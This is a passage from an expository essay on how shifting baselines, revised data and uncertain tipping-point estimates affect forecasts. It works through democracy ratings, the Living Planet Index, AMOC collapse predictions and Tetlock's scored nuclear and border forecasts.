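Republicans' memories were closer to their party's earlier ratings, but Republicans reversed the order of two years. They rated 2020 at 59 and 2024 at 56 at the time, and now rate 2020 at 56 and 2024 at 59. Bright Line Watch suspects that they judge each year by its closing election, which Trump lost in 2020 and won in 2024. Each survey had different respondents, so some of these differences could come from changes in who identifies with each party.

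Memory can even make people see a decline where there may have been none. Mastroianni and Gilbert (2023, *The illusion of moral decline*) found that people in at least 60 countries believe morality is declining, and have believed so for at least 70 years. Yet people's ratings of their contemporaries' morality have not fallen over time. They conclude that the decline is an illusion and attribute it to biases in the information people encounter and remember. As their explanation predicts, the belief weakens, disappears or reverses when respondents are asked about people they know well, or about people who lived before the respondents were born.

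The steady ratings are weaker evidence than they look, because they could have stayed just as steady if behaviour had become worse and people had come to expect less of each other. Democrats' rating of 56 in 2017 has the same limitation. Later memories can't have affected it, but it depends on what Democrats expected of a democracy at the time.

### Stretching a concept

Levari, Gilbert and colleagues (2018), in *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment*, showed how such a standard can move within a single experiment. Students saw 1,000 dots, one at a time, ranging from very purple to very blue, and said whether each was blue. After 200 dots, blue ones became rarer for some of the students. Those students began to call dots blue that they had earlier called not blue. Students who saw the same mix throughout did not change their standard.

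The drift still occurred when the researchers told people that blue dots would definitely become rarer, and when they instructed people to be consistent and paid them for it. It also occurred with harder judgements. When threatening faces became rare, people began to see neutral faces as threatening. People acting as an ethics board rejected more ambiguous proposals when unethical ones became rare.

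People who forget past conditions usually underestimate decline, because they measure from a lower starting point. They overestimate it when their concept of the problem widens to include things they would once have ignored. Suppose a press freedom group knows of 10 jailings of journalists and 40 threatening phone calls from officials in one year, and counts only the jailings as attacks. Ten years later there are 4 jailings and still 40 calls, but the group now counts half of the calls as attacks too. Its total rises from 10 to 24, even though jailings have fallen by more than half and calls have not increased.

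But a concept can also narrow. When Levari and colleagues made blue dots more common, people became less likely to call a dot blue. A group that sees more and more jailings might likewise stop counting phone calls, so its total would understate the deterioration. This matters for the dispute over whether experts who rate democracies have become stricter, because the same effect would make them stricter if flagrant abuses had become rarer and more lenient if such abuses had become more common.

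The experiments don't show how far trained raters drift over ten years. The direction of drift may also depend on the task. Lyu, Levari and colleagues (2021) note that most research on visual search finds the opposite effect. When targets are rare, people become less willing to call an ambiguous item a target, and they miss more targets.

### When the data change

Published figures can drift even when no one's memory or judgement changes. The Living Planet Index tracks the sizes of wildlife populations relative to 1970. WWF's *Living Planet Report 2026* (2026) gives an average decline of 73% between 1970 and 2022 in monitored populations of mammals, birds, fish, reptiles and amphibians.

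Newspapers often take the 73% average decline to mean that 73% of wild animals have disappeared. Ritchie (2026), in *A 73% average decline in wildlife populations*, explains that the figure is an average of the changes in 35,803 populations, large and small. Half of those populations declined, 43% grew and 7% were stable.

The reported decline was 69% in the 2022 edition and 73% in the 2024 and 2026 editions. Ritchie points out that almost none of this change happened in recent years. The estimates changed all the way back to 1970 because researchers added populations and, after 2022, left out non-native species. The figures therefore don't show that wildlife fell sharply between the 2022 and 2024 editions and then held steady. Anyone who forecast in 2022 that the next edition would report a decline of at least 72% was right, but for reasons that had little to do with what happened to animals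 after 2022.

The calculation matters as much as the data. For each population, researchers divide each year's size by the previous year's. They take a geometric mean of these ratios, in which a doubling and a halving cancel out, and multiply the previous year's index by the result. Toszogyova, Smyčka and Storch (2024), in *Mathematical biases in the calculation of the Living Planet Index*, defend this kind of average but show that it can go wrong when there are few counts. Take a stable population of three animals that surveyors sometimes miscount. One pair of surveys finds 3 and then 5, and another finds 3 and then 1. The errors are equal, at two animals in each direction, but the ratios are 5/3 and 1/3, and

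√(5/3 × 1/3) ≈ 0.75

so the index falls by 25% although the population never changed.

Zeros cause a larger problem. A growth rate from zero is undefined, so when a series contains a zero, the method adds 1% of the population's average size to every count in that series. A population that disappears from the counts therefore registers as a drop of roughly 99%. Biologists seldom start counting where there are no animals, so zeros are more common at the end of a series than at the beginning. When Toszogyova and colleagues removed the zeros, the final index rose from about 33% of its 1970 level to about 52%.

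Some of those zeros are real local extinctions, which a wildlife index should not ignore. Toszogyova and colleagues would analyse extinctions separately. In *Balancing data treatments with geographic and taxonomic representation*, McRae, Marconi and colleagues, who run the index, defend their use of zeros and short series and argue that such choices affect which animals and regions the index represents. Representation makes a big difference to the estimated decline. In *The Diversity-Weighted Living Planet Index*, McRae, Deinet and Freeman (2017) calculated a decline of 58% from 1970 to 2012 when they gave more weight to groups and regions with more species, and 20% when they did not.

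The early years especially influence the index because every later value builds on them. For 1974 to 1977, a single declining population of vipers represented all the reptiles and amphibians on land across Europe and northern Asia. The region's index ended 17% below its starting level with those four records included, but 72% above it when they were removed. The global index no longer includes that population, but Toszogyova and colleagues say that other single populations still represent whole groups.

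None of this shows that wildlife is doing well. As Toszogyova and colleagues acknowledge, people may have turned many habitats into farmland before anyone counted the animals there, in which case those losses never entered the data. The index also starts in 1970, so it leaves out all earlier changes. If hunters had nearly wiped out a species by 1969 and its numbers have since doubled, that increase raises the index even if the population is still far below its natural level.

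Sometimes a data series ends. The World Bank stopped publishing *Doing Business*, its ranking of countries' business regulations, in 2021 after it found irregularities in the data. A forecasting question about a country's rank in 2025 could not have been settled unless its author had named a substitute ranking or said when to cancel the question.

### Which years are pre-industrial?

The Paris Agreement does not specify which years count as "pre-industrial". The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change uses the average temperature for 1850–1900, the earliest period with thermometer readings from enough of the world to estimate a global average. But factories had been burning coal for decades by then. In its 2021 assessment, the panel estimated that the world had warmed by about 0.1°C between 1750 and 1850–1900, with a likely range from 0.1°C of cooling to 0.3°C of warming.

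That tenth of a degree can determine whether a forecast was correct. Long-term warming was about 1.4°C at the start of 2026, but would be about 1.5°C if measured from 1750. A forecast that the world would reach 1.5°C by then could therefore be correct only on the earlier baseline. Scientists have mostly estimated the harm from 1.5°C of warming relative to 1850–1900, so measuring the same 1.5°C limit from 1750 would make it stricter, even though 1750 sounds closer to what "pre-industrial" means.

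Weather services often use a 30-year average instead, currently 1991–2020, and update it every ten years. By that standard, 2024 was about 0.7°C warmer than normal, compared with about 1.55°C above the 1850–1900 average. The recent average helps a farmer judge whether this spring is unusual, but each update would make a forecast of warming "above normal" over several decades harder to fulfil.

### Holding the standard still

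The simplest remedy is to state the baseline in the question as a number. "The stock will be below 75,000 tonnes in 2020" does not depend on what anyone remembers as normal, or on later corrections to the figure for 1980. But this works only if someone measured the earlier state. A researcher quoted in Imperial College London's *Village bird study highlights loss of wildlife knowledge* (2009) warned that time can distort memories of past conditions, and that nothing can replace long-term independent monitoring.

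When a question names the edition of an index that will decide it, forecasters can also save a copy of the data. A question about change should take its starting and final values from the same edition, so that a revision to the whole series isn't mistaken for a change in the world. But an archived edition preserves errors that are discovered later. A question could therefore use the old edition for the official score and also report the result from the newest one. If the two results differ, readers will know that the revision is the reason.

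Organisations that rely on raters can freeze the codebook, the written instructions for scoring a case. This prevents changes like Freedom House's rewording of its questions around 2006. But a frozen codebook may have no category for a method of repression that rulers invent later. Raters can also change how they interpret the same words. In an experiment by Levari and colleagues, the answers of people paid to be consistent drifted even though the question, "is this dot blue?", stayed the same.

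Anchoring vignettes can detect that kind of drift. These are fixed descriptions of hypothetical cases that every rater scores along with the real ones. If the score for an unchanged description falls, the raters have become stricter. Bright Line Watch has something close to this, because its experts have rated a hypothetical illiberal democracy at 47 and a hypothetical strong democracy at 93. Their rating of 60 for the United States in July 2026 puts the country 28% of the way from the first to the second:

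(60 − 47) ÷ (93 − 47) ≈ 0.28

If experts in 2030 rated the two hypothetical countries at 40 and 90 and the United States at 54, the United States would still be 28% of the way from the lower-rated country to the higher-rated one. Its rating would then have fallen six points because the experts had become stricter.

This correction assumes that people judge the hypothetical country and the real one by the same standard. An expert who is angry about the news might become harsher towards the United States but not towards an invented country, and the vignettes would not reveal that change. Raters who remember their earlier score for a vignette may also repeat it to appear consistent.

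Blind re-rating does the same with real cases, such as an anonymized election from 2005 mixed in with recent ones. Suppose a country's elections scored 3.0 out of 4 in 2005 and 2.2 in 2025. If new raters give the 2005 election 2.6, about half of the apparent decline comes from a change in standards. Re-rating can show that the standards differ, but not which is better.

Keeping raters blind is also difficult. Specialists will recognise a famous election even without its name, and knowing the outcome may change how they read the early signs. Old files are often thinner too, because fewer journalists and monitors were reporting abuses at the time. New raters may then give an old election a high score simply because they know less about its abuses, which would hide that raters have become stricter.

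## Can early warning signals say when a climate system will tip?

An ocean current may have a tipping point, a level of pressure beyond which it moves to a different state and does not easily return. Nobody has to choose that threshold, and the current isn't scored by raters who might become stricter over the years. Many climate scientists think they can tell when a system is approaching a tipping point, because it recovers more and more slowly from small disturbances. A few have used this slowdown to estimate when a system will tip.

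### A ball in a valley

A climate system that can tip is like a ball at the bottom of a valley, pushed about by gusts of wind. The ball's position represents the state of the system, and the gusts represent the weather. The valley's shape depends on an outside pressure, such as the amount of fresh water running into the North Atlantic. In a steep valley, the ball rolls back quickly after each gust. As the pressure rises, the valley becomes shallower, so the ball strays further and takes longer to return. At the tipping point, the valley floor meets the ridge beside it, and the ball rolls into another valley. Lowering the pressure a little restores the old valley, but the ball stays in the new one.

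The recovery rate λ measures how fast the ball returns. At λ = 1 per year, a displaced ball gets about 63% of the way back within a year, and at λ = 0.2 only 18%. If the gusts have strength σ and are independent of each other, then

variance of the position = σ²/(2λ)

correlation between observations a time Δt apart = exp(−λΔt)

When λ falls from 1 to 0.2 per year, the variance rises fivefold, from 0.5σ² to 2.5σ², and the correlation between one year's position and the next rises from 0.37 to 0.82. Scientists call this critical slowing down. It appeals to them because they can look for it without knowing how the system works, if they have a long record of one suitable quantity.

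### From a slowdown to a date

Extrapolating to a date takes more assumptions. The usual ones are that the system has the simplest kind of tipping point, called a fold or saddle-node bifurcation, and that the pressure rises steadily. Let *r* be how far the pressure still has to rise to reach the threshold. Near the threshold, the state *x* changes at the rate

dx/dt = *r* − *x*²

The ball can rest at *x* = √*r*, and the top of the ridge is at −√*r*. After a small push of size *d*, the ball returns at a rate of about 2√*r* × *d*. So λ = 2√*r*, and λ² = 4*r*. If the pressure rises steadily, *r* and λ² both fall in a straight line, reaching zero at the tipping point.

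Suppose the recovery rate λ was 1.0 per year in 1950 and 0.8 in 2000. Then λ² fell from 1.00 to 0.64, or by 0.0072 a year, and at that pace it will reach zero near 2089. If λ had been 0.9 in 2000, λ² would have been 0.81 and would reach zero near 2213. A difference of 0.1 in the recovery rate therefore moves the date by 124 years. Fifty years of data could not tell the two rates apart, because an estimate of a recovery rate of 0.8 from fifty years of monthly data has a standard error of about 0.18, according to a formula in *Warning of a forthcoming collapse of the Atlantic meridional overturning circulation* (Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen, 2023).

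Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen's paper on the Atlantic Meridional Overturning Circulation (AMOC) is the best-known attempt to use early warning signals to estimate when a climate system will tip. The AMOC carries warm surface water north and returns cold, deep water south. Instruments have measured it continuously only since 2004, which is far too short a record for this purpose, so they used the sea surface temperature of the subpolar North Atlantic from 1870 to 2020 as a stand-in. To remove the effect of global warming, they subtracted twice the change in the global average sea surface temperature, because the region warms faster than the average.

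They assumed that the circulation has a fold and was in equilibrium until some year, which they estimated as 1924, after which the pressure on it rose at a constant rate. Variance and correlation both rose above their earlier range around 1970. Extrapolating from these two statistics gave a tipping date of 2057. A second method, which fits the whole model to the temperatures at once, gave 2065, with a 95% interval from 2037 to 2109.

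These figures include a correction that Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen reported in *CorrectionNatureCommunications2023*, a 2024 note to their archive. A coding error had shifted the second estimate by eight years, which is small compared with the other uncertainties. To get the interval, they simulated 1,000 histories with the fitted model and estimated the date again from each. The interval therefore measures how far off the date could be if the model is right, and they acknowledge that the full uncertainty is larger. They also repeated the calculation with other corrections for global warming.

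| Multiple of global warming subtracted | Estimated tipping year | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2123 | 2075–2288 |
| 2 | 2065 | 2037–2109 |
| 3 | 2068 | 2037–2101 |

They subtracted twice the global change because that best matched other estimates of the circulation between 1957 and 2004. That is a sensible reason, but earlier researchers had subtracted it only once, and that change alone makes the estimated tipping date 58 years later.

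### From 2050 to never

A year later, Ben-Yami, Morr and colleagues published the most thorough criticism, *Uncertainties too large to predict tipping times of major Earth system components* (2024). They first tested the methods on 10,000 simulated records of a system that cannot tip. Its average drifted, and its disturbances became more correlated over time, as can easily happen in nature. The Ditlevsens' method still gave a tipping date every time, because it assumes that a tipping point lies ahead. A method that extrapolates the correlation between successive observations gave a date in about three quarters of cases.

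The assumption that pressure on the system grows steadily is also doubtful. The warming effect of carbon dioxide has grown at a roughly constant rate since 1850. Ben-Yami and colleagues point out that this would continue in only the most extreme of the standard scenarios, in which the fossil-fuel economy expands rapidly and governments do nothing about the climate. Pollution particles probably also held back the weakening of the AMOC in past decades, an effect that the assumption of steady growth leaves out.

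The temperatures also may not represent the circulation. Winds and clouds affect the subpolar North Atlantic too, and the link between its temperature and the AMOC changes over time. *Regime shifts of AMOC-sea surface temperature relationship* describes three distinct regimes in this link and projects another shift this century. The subpolar region may also have its own tipping point, in which case the slowdown could be real but signal that tipping point rather than the AMOC's.

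The most damaging objection is that gaps in the data can produce a false warning signal. Measurements were sparse until the middle of the twentieth century, and HadISST, the data set that Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen used, fills gaps with values close to the average. Suppose the true temperature always swings by the same amount, but half of the early months were filled in with the average. The early variance will then be half of the later variance. By the formula above, an analyst who saw the variance double would conclude that the recovery rate had halved, even though only the number of measurements had changed. Ben-Yami and colleagues compared several data sets and found that the variance rises throughout the period only in HadISST.

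They used the same method and got tipping dates ranging from the 2000s to beyond 4700, depending on the data set and on which temperatures they used to represent the AMOC. When they allowed for uncertainty in the observations, the dates ranged from 2050 to infinity, which includes the possibility that the AMOC never collapses.

Ben-Yami and colleagues do not reject critical slowing down itself. Direct estimates of the recovery rate are much less sensitive to gap-filling than variance is, and they still show a significant loss of stability across several temperature indices. *Reconciled warning signals in observations and models imply approaching AMOC tipping point* (2025) reports a similar loss in the eastern subpolar North Atlantic, in both observations and climate models. The models match the observed signal only at levels of warming beyond the Paris goal, which may mean they are too stable.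 Together, these results are reasonable evidence that something in the North Atlantic now recovers more slowly than it used to. The claim that it will tip in 2065 needs several further assumptions, at least two of which look wrong.

### What the instruments have measured

Direct measurements now cover just enough years to show a trend. *Meridionally consistent decline in the observed western boundary contribution* (Xing, Elipot and colleagues, 2026) reports that the circulation at 26.5°N, where the record is longest, weakened by 0.09 ± 0.08 sverdrups a year between 2004 and 2023. A sverdrup is a million cubic metres of water per second. The total loss is about 1.7 sverdrups, or a tenth of the flow.

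Xing and colleagues also applied a single method to moorings at four latitudes along the western edge of the Atlantic. The deep flow weakened at all four, though not significantly at the northernmost. At 26.5°N, it declined nearly three times as steeply as the whole circulation, because changes on the eastern side partly offset the western decline. The results also depend on the method. At 16.5°N, an older calculation that assumes the water is still at a depth of 4,950 metres gives a slight strengthening. The new one, which measures the flow relative to 1,000 metres, gives the steepest decline of the four latitudes.

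A significant trend may not be caused by global warming, because the AMOC also varies naturally over decades. In June 2026, 61 specialists met to discuss whether the AMOC could collapse. MacGilchrist, Frajka-Williams and colleagues (2026), in *Collapse of the Atlantic Ocean circulation*, report broad agreement that it will weaken as the world warms, but also that about twenty years of measurements are not enough to isolate the human contribution. The specialists disagreed most about whether it has weakened since 1850. They broadly agreed that statistical early warning signals are "not yet fit for purpose" in the real ocean.

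Some researchers look for warnings in the physics instead. In *Physics-based early warning signal shows that AMOC is on tipping course*, van Westen, Kliphuis and Dijkstra (2024) simulated a collapse of the circulation in a detailed climate model and found that the amount of fresh water the circulation carried across the Atlantic's southern boundary reached a minimum beforehand. In *Abrupt Gulf Stream path changes are a precursor to a collapse*, van Westen and Dijkstra (2026) describe another simulation, in which the Gulf Stream jumped 219 km north within two years, a few decades before the collapse. Satellites have recorded a gradual northward drift since 1993 but no jump. A jump would be hard to miss or to blame on gap-filling, so it is a better warning sign than a change in variance. But the evidence that it precedes a collapse comes from one ocean model, driven by a slow increase in fresh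 water rather than by carbon dioxide.

### False alarms and missed ones

Systems without a tipping point can also slow down. Rietkerk, Skiba and colleagues (2025), in *Ambiguity of early warning signals for climate tipping points*, ran a simple model of the AMOC twice while adding more and more fresh water. The circulation collapsed abruptly when the feedback between salt and flow was strong, and declined smoothly and reversibly when it was weak. Variance, correlation and recovery rate all gave significant warnings in both runs. A slowing system may therefore be heading for a gradual, reversible change.

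Scientists also can't tell from slowing which other state the system would move to. Lohmann (2026), in *Predicting tipping points*, points out that the AMOC might shut down in one region and continue in another, and that simulations of the Greenland ice sheet have at least four stable states, some with half the ice left. Scientists need a detailed model of the system to find out whether a signal means a collapse or a minor rearrangement. Lohmann calls this a catch-22, because the signals were attractive as a way to manage without such a model.

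An alarm can be missed because the record is too short. In *Early warning signals of Atlantic Meridional Overturning Circulation collapse*, Boulton, Allison and Lenton (2014) found signals up to 250 years before the circulation collapsed in a climate model, but only after about 550 years of monitoring. Researchers may also watch the wrong quantity. In several models, the strength of the circulation, the obvious quantity to watch, gives no statistical warning before the collapse.

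A strong gust can also push the ball over the ridge before the valley disappears. In the fold equation, the height of the ridge above the valley floor is proportional to *r* to the power 3/2, so the ridge has lost about 65% of its height when the pressure is halfway to the threshold. Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen take this into account. With the figures from their first method, a 50-year window of data can give a useful warning only between about 1998 and 2037. Before then, the rise in variance is too small to detect, and afterwards, the average wait for a disturbance large enough to tip the system is less than fifty years.

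Scientists test the signals on systems that have already tipped, which creates a bias that is easier to overlook. They find these systems in the distant past. *Climate tipping as a noisy bifurcation* (2010) describes tests on ancient climate shifts, including an "excellent prediction" of the cooling that ended the Earth's greenhouse climate about 34 million years ago. But such tests can only measure how often a warning comes before a known shift, not how often it is a false alarm. Suppose that 10 of 100 systems are approaching a tipping point, and that the signal appears in 80% of those and in 20% of the rest. It will appear in 8 systems that are about to tip and in 18 that are not, so less than a third of the alarms will be right.

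Picking cases by their outcome can even create a false signal. If gusts happen to push a ball over the ridge, it may first linger near the top, where the ground is almost flat. Its last recorded positions will then look like slowing down, although the valley never changed. A fair test would include long stretches of record in which nothing happened, without telling the analysts which ones they were. No such test is possible for the modern AMOC, because nobody has measured it during a collapse.

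### Past the threshold but still in place

When a ball's valley disappears, the ball starts to roll very slowly because the ground is still nearly level, so it drops only later. Lohmann illustrates this with the fold equation, in which *r* falls steadily from 1 to −1 over 15 units of time. The pressure crosses the threshold at 7.5. Solving the equation puts the collapse about 4.6 units later, when *r* is −0.6. Variance and correlation rise most steeply just before the collapse, long after the pressure has crossed the threshold. Anyone who waited for a clear statistical signal would get it too late to keep the pressure below the threshold.

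The system might still be saved after the pressure crosses the threshold. If the pressure falls again quickly enough, the valley re-forms with the ball still in it. Ritchie and Wunderling (2026) note that slow parts of the climate system could survive a temporary overshoot of their thresholds in this way. Three dates matter: when the pressure crosses the threshold, when it becomes too late to reverse course, and when the collapse becomes visible. The second date depends on how fast people could cut the pressure as well as on the ocean. "Will the AMOC pass the point of no return by 2050?" therefore fails the clairvoyance test until someone specifies which rescue efforts count.

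Chance makes it harder still to date when a collapse became inevitable. Kopp, Gilmore and colleagues (2025) point out in *‘Tipping points’ confuse and can distract from urgent climate action* that in some climate models, the AMOC sometimes collapses and sometimes does not under identical greenhouse gas emissions. After a real collapse, scientists could use a good model to test whether it would still have happened if greenhouse gases had been held at their 2040 level, their 2050 level and so on. They might find that the AMOC collapses in 10% of runs at the 2040 level and 60% of runs at the 2050 level. Those figures would be useful, but they would not give a date on which the collapse became inevitable. If the AMOC never collapsed, scientists would find it even harder to say how close it had come.

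A physical marker of the onset could allow a collapse to be detected closer to the point of commitment. *Critical ocean physics on the edge of AMOC instability* (2026) examines the unstable state between temporary weakening and collapse in a global ocean model. In that state, the effects of heating, cooling and fresh water on the density of the surface water almost cancel out across the regions that supply the deep flow. The circulation collapses if the water becomes lighter and recovers if it becomes heavier. Monitoring the exchanges of heat and fresh water in these regions might reveal the start of a collapse while the current was still flowing, if the real ocean behaves like the model.

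### "If the world warms by this much"

Many scientists prefer to estimate the level of warming at which a system would tip rather than the date, because predicting a date requires predicting future emissions as well as how the ocean will respond. The usual estimate of the AMOC's threshold is 4°C above pre-industrial temperatures, with a range from 1.4°C to 8°C.

No observation is likely to refute an estimate that wide. If the AMOC were still strong at 3°C of warming, the threshold could be 4°C. Even at 5°C, a defender could say that the threshold was 6°C, or that the collapse had begun but was not yet visible. Only a strong AMOC after centuries of warming above 8°C would clearly contradict the whole range.

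A more basic problem with the estimate is that the circulation may have no single tipping temperature. In *Failure to track a stable AMOC state under rapid climate change*, van Westen, Börner and Dijkstra (2026) raised carbon dioxide at three speeds in the same model. At 0.5 parts per million a year, the circulation was still stable at 5.5°C of warming. At 2.5 and 5 parts per million a year, it began to collapse at about 2°C. Under slow warming, the surface and the deep ocean become less dense at similar rates, so surface water in the north can still sink. Under fast warming, the surface becomes less dense more quickly than the deep ocean, which hinders sinking. Atmospheric carbon dioxide has recently risen by about 2.6 parts per million a year.

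The 2°C in this experiment is not a forecast for the real ocean, because the modellers added a large amount of fresh water to the North Atlantic to correct a bias that makes the model too stable. When they added less, the circulation recovered in a middle emissions scenario where it had collapsed with the larger amount. But the experiment still counts against any threshold stated in degrees alone, because the result in the same model depended on the speed of warming.

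Other models differ on whether a collapse is possible at all. In *Continued Atlantic overturning circulation even under climate extremes*, Baker, Bell and colleagues (2025) ran 34 models with extreme greenhouse gas levels or extreme amounts of fresh water. The AMOC weakened in all of them but never stopped completely, because winds over the Southern Ocean kept drawing deep water up. In the model used in *Reversible Atlantic overturning despite continued Greenland ice sheet melt* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2026), the circulation weakened roughly in proportion to warming of up to 10°C. It became weak enough to count as collapsed by a common kind of definition, but recovered promptly when the world cooled.

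Part of this disagreement may be about the word "collapse". Van Westen and colleagues use it for a lasting shift to a very weak flow, whereas Baker and colleagues rule out a complete stop, so a very weak flow that never stops could fit both claims. The specialists who met in June 2026 disagreed about whether to adopt a fixed threshold for collapse while they understand the system so poorly. Until they agree, forecasters could test for severe weakening by asking whether the average flow at 26.5°N over ten years will be below 8 sverdrups. They could come closer to testing for irreversible change by asking whether it stays below that level for thirty years after temperatures stop rising.

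Where models disagree, researchers can also ask specialists for their own probabilities at each level of warming, a method known as expert elicitation. Suppose a panel gives a collapse a 5% chance if warming peaks at 2°C, 20% at 3°C and 50% at 5°C. If those peaks have probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%, the overall chance is

(0.6 × 0.05) + (0.3 × 0.20) + (0.1 × 0.50) = 14%

If governments then cut emissions sharply, the weights change but the panel's figures can stay the same. However, the experts have mostly read the same model studies, so ten who agree may provide little more evidence than one.

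### What would count against each forecast

If the AMOC is still strong in 2110, the Ditlevsens' interval will have been wrong, provided that emissions followed the path they assumed. If emissions fell sharply, their forecast will not have been tested. A collapse in 2030 would also fall outside the interval. Evidence can come before 2110, however. In their model, the variance of the temperature index should have reached about 1.8 times its pre-1924 level by 2020, and should reach about 2.4 times that level by 2040. A 50-year window would show the rise late because it includes decades of older data, but if variance stopped rising in a data set with few gaps, that would count against the predicted date within a few decades.

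Expert probabilities can lose support but are very hard to refute. Suppose one panel gives the Atlantic overturning circulation (AMOC) a 50% chance of collapsing at 5°C of warming, and another gives it 5%. If the world reaches 5°C and the AMOC survives, the odds shift towards the second panel by a factor of 1.9 (0.95 ÷ 0.50). If it collapses, they shift towards the first by a factor of ten (0.50 ÷ 0.05). There is only one AMOC, so nobody will ever be able to check whether such collapses happen as often as either panel predicted.

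A forecast that states the amount of warming, its speed and an early physical sign would be easier to test. An earlier version of *Failure to track a stable AMOC state under rapid climate change* comes close to this. It puts the onset of collapse at around 2.5°C at the projected rates of warming, which the world could reach in about 2060. At onset, the surface exchanges of heat and fresh water switch from making the northern surface water heavier overall to making it lighter. If the world warmed by 2.5°C at the projected rate and those exchanges were still clearly making the water heavier, the forecast would be wrong, and people would know this decades before they could be sure about the current itself.

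### Whether to speak of tipping points at all

Kopp and colleagues think the term "tipping point" does more harm than good. Researchers now apply it to ocean currents, ice sheets, electric cars and food waste, which have little in common. Even within the climate system, it fits some cases better than others. The loss of an ice sheet feeds on itself and is irreversible, but takes far longer than a human lifetime. Arctic summer sea ice shrinks in step with warming and seems to have no point of no return. The word "point" also implies a single threshold that science could in principle find. The AMOC may not have one, since identical emissions lead to different outcomes in some models.

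They also doubt that the idea prompts people to act. Tipping points are abstract and hard to recognise while they happen, so they are unlikely to provoke the political response that a flood or a heatwave can. Evidence on this is thin. In one experiment, people who read about tipping points and people who read about steady climate change did not differ significantly in how controllable they thought the problem was.

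*Reflecting on the science of climate tipping points* (Stocker, Jones and colleagues, 2025) defends research on tipping points as part of planning for unlikely events with very large consequences. It points out that the AMOC weakened repeatedly during the last ice age, so abrupt change is not just a product of simple models. This part of the reply is sound, although the specialists at the 2026 workshop now find the evidence for a total collapse in that period less robust than they once did. Kopp and colleagues agree that many of these changes deserve study and object mainly to putting them all under one label.

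The two sides disagree more about whether uncertain thresholds can guide policy. Suppose, for simplicity, that the AMOC has a temperature threshold that is equally likely to lie anywhere between 1.4°C and 8°C. Each further tenth of a degree then has about a 1.5% chance of crossing it. With consequences this severe, that is a good reason to avoid every tenth of a degree, as Stocker and colleagues would want. But the risk is the same for each tenth, so it gives governments no reason to set their limit at 1.5°C rather than 1.6°C. This is what Kopp and colleagues mean when they say that tipping points are a poor basis for choosing targets.

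## How have past forecasts of slow decline turned out?

The forecasts of an Atlantic collapse cannot be scored for decades, but some older forecasts of slow political change already have been. They include the nuclear forecasts that the psychologist Philip Tetlock collected in 1988 and 1997. In 1997 he also asked about border changes over the same periods of 5, 10 and 25 years. The last period ended in 2022, and Tetlock and colleagues then scored all the forecasts.

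### Bombs and borders

Only 13 forecasters took part in 1988 and 34 in 1997. Four of the 1988 group were specialists in nuclear weapons. Of the 1997 group, 11 were nuclear specialists and 9 had written about secession, civil war or border disputes. The rest were highly educated people from other fields.

To give forecasters a reasonable chance, Tetlock and colleagues looked for changes that were rare but not extremely rare, happening in 5% to 25% of cases over 25 years. They asked about nuclear weapons in countries that had a weapons programme, had once had one, or could plausibly start one, and left out countries like Iceland and Fiji, which nobody expected to build a bomb. For borders, they picked places where an attentive newspaper reader could imagine a dispute. The change in question happened in nine of the 40 border questions, including those on Sudan and on Russia and Ukraine.

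These are the mean squared errors. The base-rate forecast gives every question the same probability, which is how often such changes later happened. Nobody could have known that frequency at the time.

| Topic and horizon | Always "no change" | Always the base rate | Specialists | Others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear, 5 years | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.03 |
| Nuclear, 10 years | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.03 | 0.06 |
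| Nuclear, 25 years | 0.12 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.08 |
| Borders, 5 years | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Borders, 10 years | 0.13 | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| Borders, 25 years | 0.23 | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

At 25 years, the nuclear specialists' error was half that of the base-rate forecast. On average, they had given a probability of 72% to the countries that later declared they had a bomb and 9% to those that did not, while the other forecasters gave 52% and 13%. The specialists had no advantage on questions about borders, where by 25 years neither group did much better than the base rate.

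*Exploring the limits on Meliorism*, a reply to commentators by Tetlock and colleagues, adds a measure of how well forecasters ranked the cases. It is roughly the chance that they gave a higher probability to a country where the change happened than to one where it did not. On nuclear questions, specialists' scores barely fell, from 98% at 5 years to 97% at 25, while other forecasters' scores fell from 93% to 89%. On border questions, both groups' scores fell from about 86% to 75%.

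The political scientist Daniel Treisman, one of the commentators, thinks specialists do best where causes are regular enough to learn but not so regular that outsiders can see them. A country that builds a nuclear bomb needs certain technology and a strong motive, whereas borders change for many local reasons. Tetlock and colleagues find this explanation convincing, but Treisman proposed it after seeing the results for two topics.

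The nuclear result also depends on very few countries. Tetlock and colleagues calculate that a government acting whenever a specialist's five-year forecast reached 30% would have caught 82% of the cases of proliferation, with a false-alarm rate of 4%. But Pakistan, in the 1997 round, was the only country to declare that it had a bomb within five years of a forecast. The 82% therefore means that 9 of the 11 specialists gave Pakistan at least a 30% chance. The specialists' worst miss was Iran, to which they gave a 52% chance over 25 years, slightly more than the others did.

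### Rerunning history

Iran came close to building a bomb, so one could argue that the specialists were nearly right. Tetlock and colleagues rescored the forecasts as if several near misses had happened. If Iran had become a nuclear power, the specialists' lead would have grown from 0.40 to 0.43 standard deviations. If Saudi Arabia, Iraq and Libya had then followed, everyone's errors would have risen sharply and the lead would have shrunk to 0.36. Independence for Quebec, Scotland and Kurdistan would have slightly raised the errors on borders, but the groups would still have been about equally accurate.

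They also rescored outcomes that people could reasonably dispute, and the result held under most of the obvious alternative codings. India exploded a nuclear device in 1974 but declared itself a nuclear power only after its tests in 1998. Treating it as a declared power from 1988 left both groups' five-year scores unchanged. Counting a change in the border between China and India raised both groups' 25-year error from 0.15 to 0.17.

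People who dismiss a rare catastrophe will have the best forecasting record until it happens. In 1997 the nuclear specialists gave an average chance of 5% that someone would use a nuclear weapon in combat within ten years, and the other forecasters gave 13%. No one did, so the specialists scored better. If a nuclear war had broken out by 2007, the specialists' average error on the 10-year and 25-year questions would have been 0.85, against 0.73 for the others.

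Tetlock and colleagues therefore recommend a logarithmic score for such questions, which is the negative logarithm of the probability given to what actually happened. If a war breaks out, a forecast of 1% scores 4.6, twice the penalty of a 10% forecast, which scores 2.3. Under mean squared error, they would score 0.98 and 0.81, a much smaller difference. A logarithmic score penalizes overconfidence more heavily, but it still can't show who was right about a war that hasn't happened.

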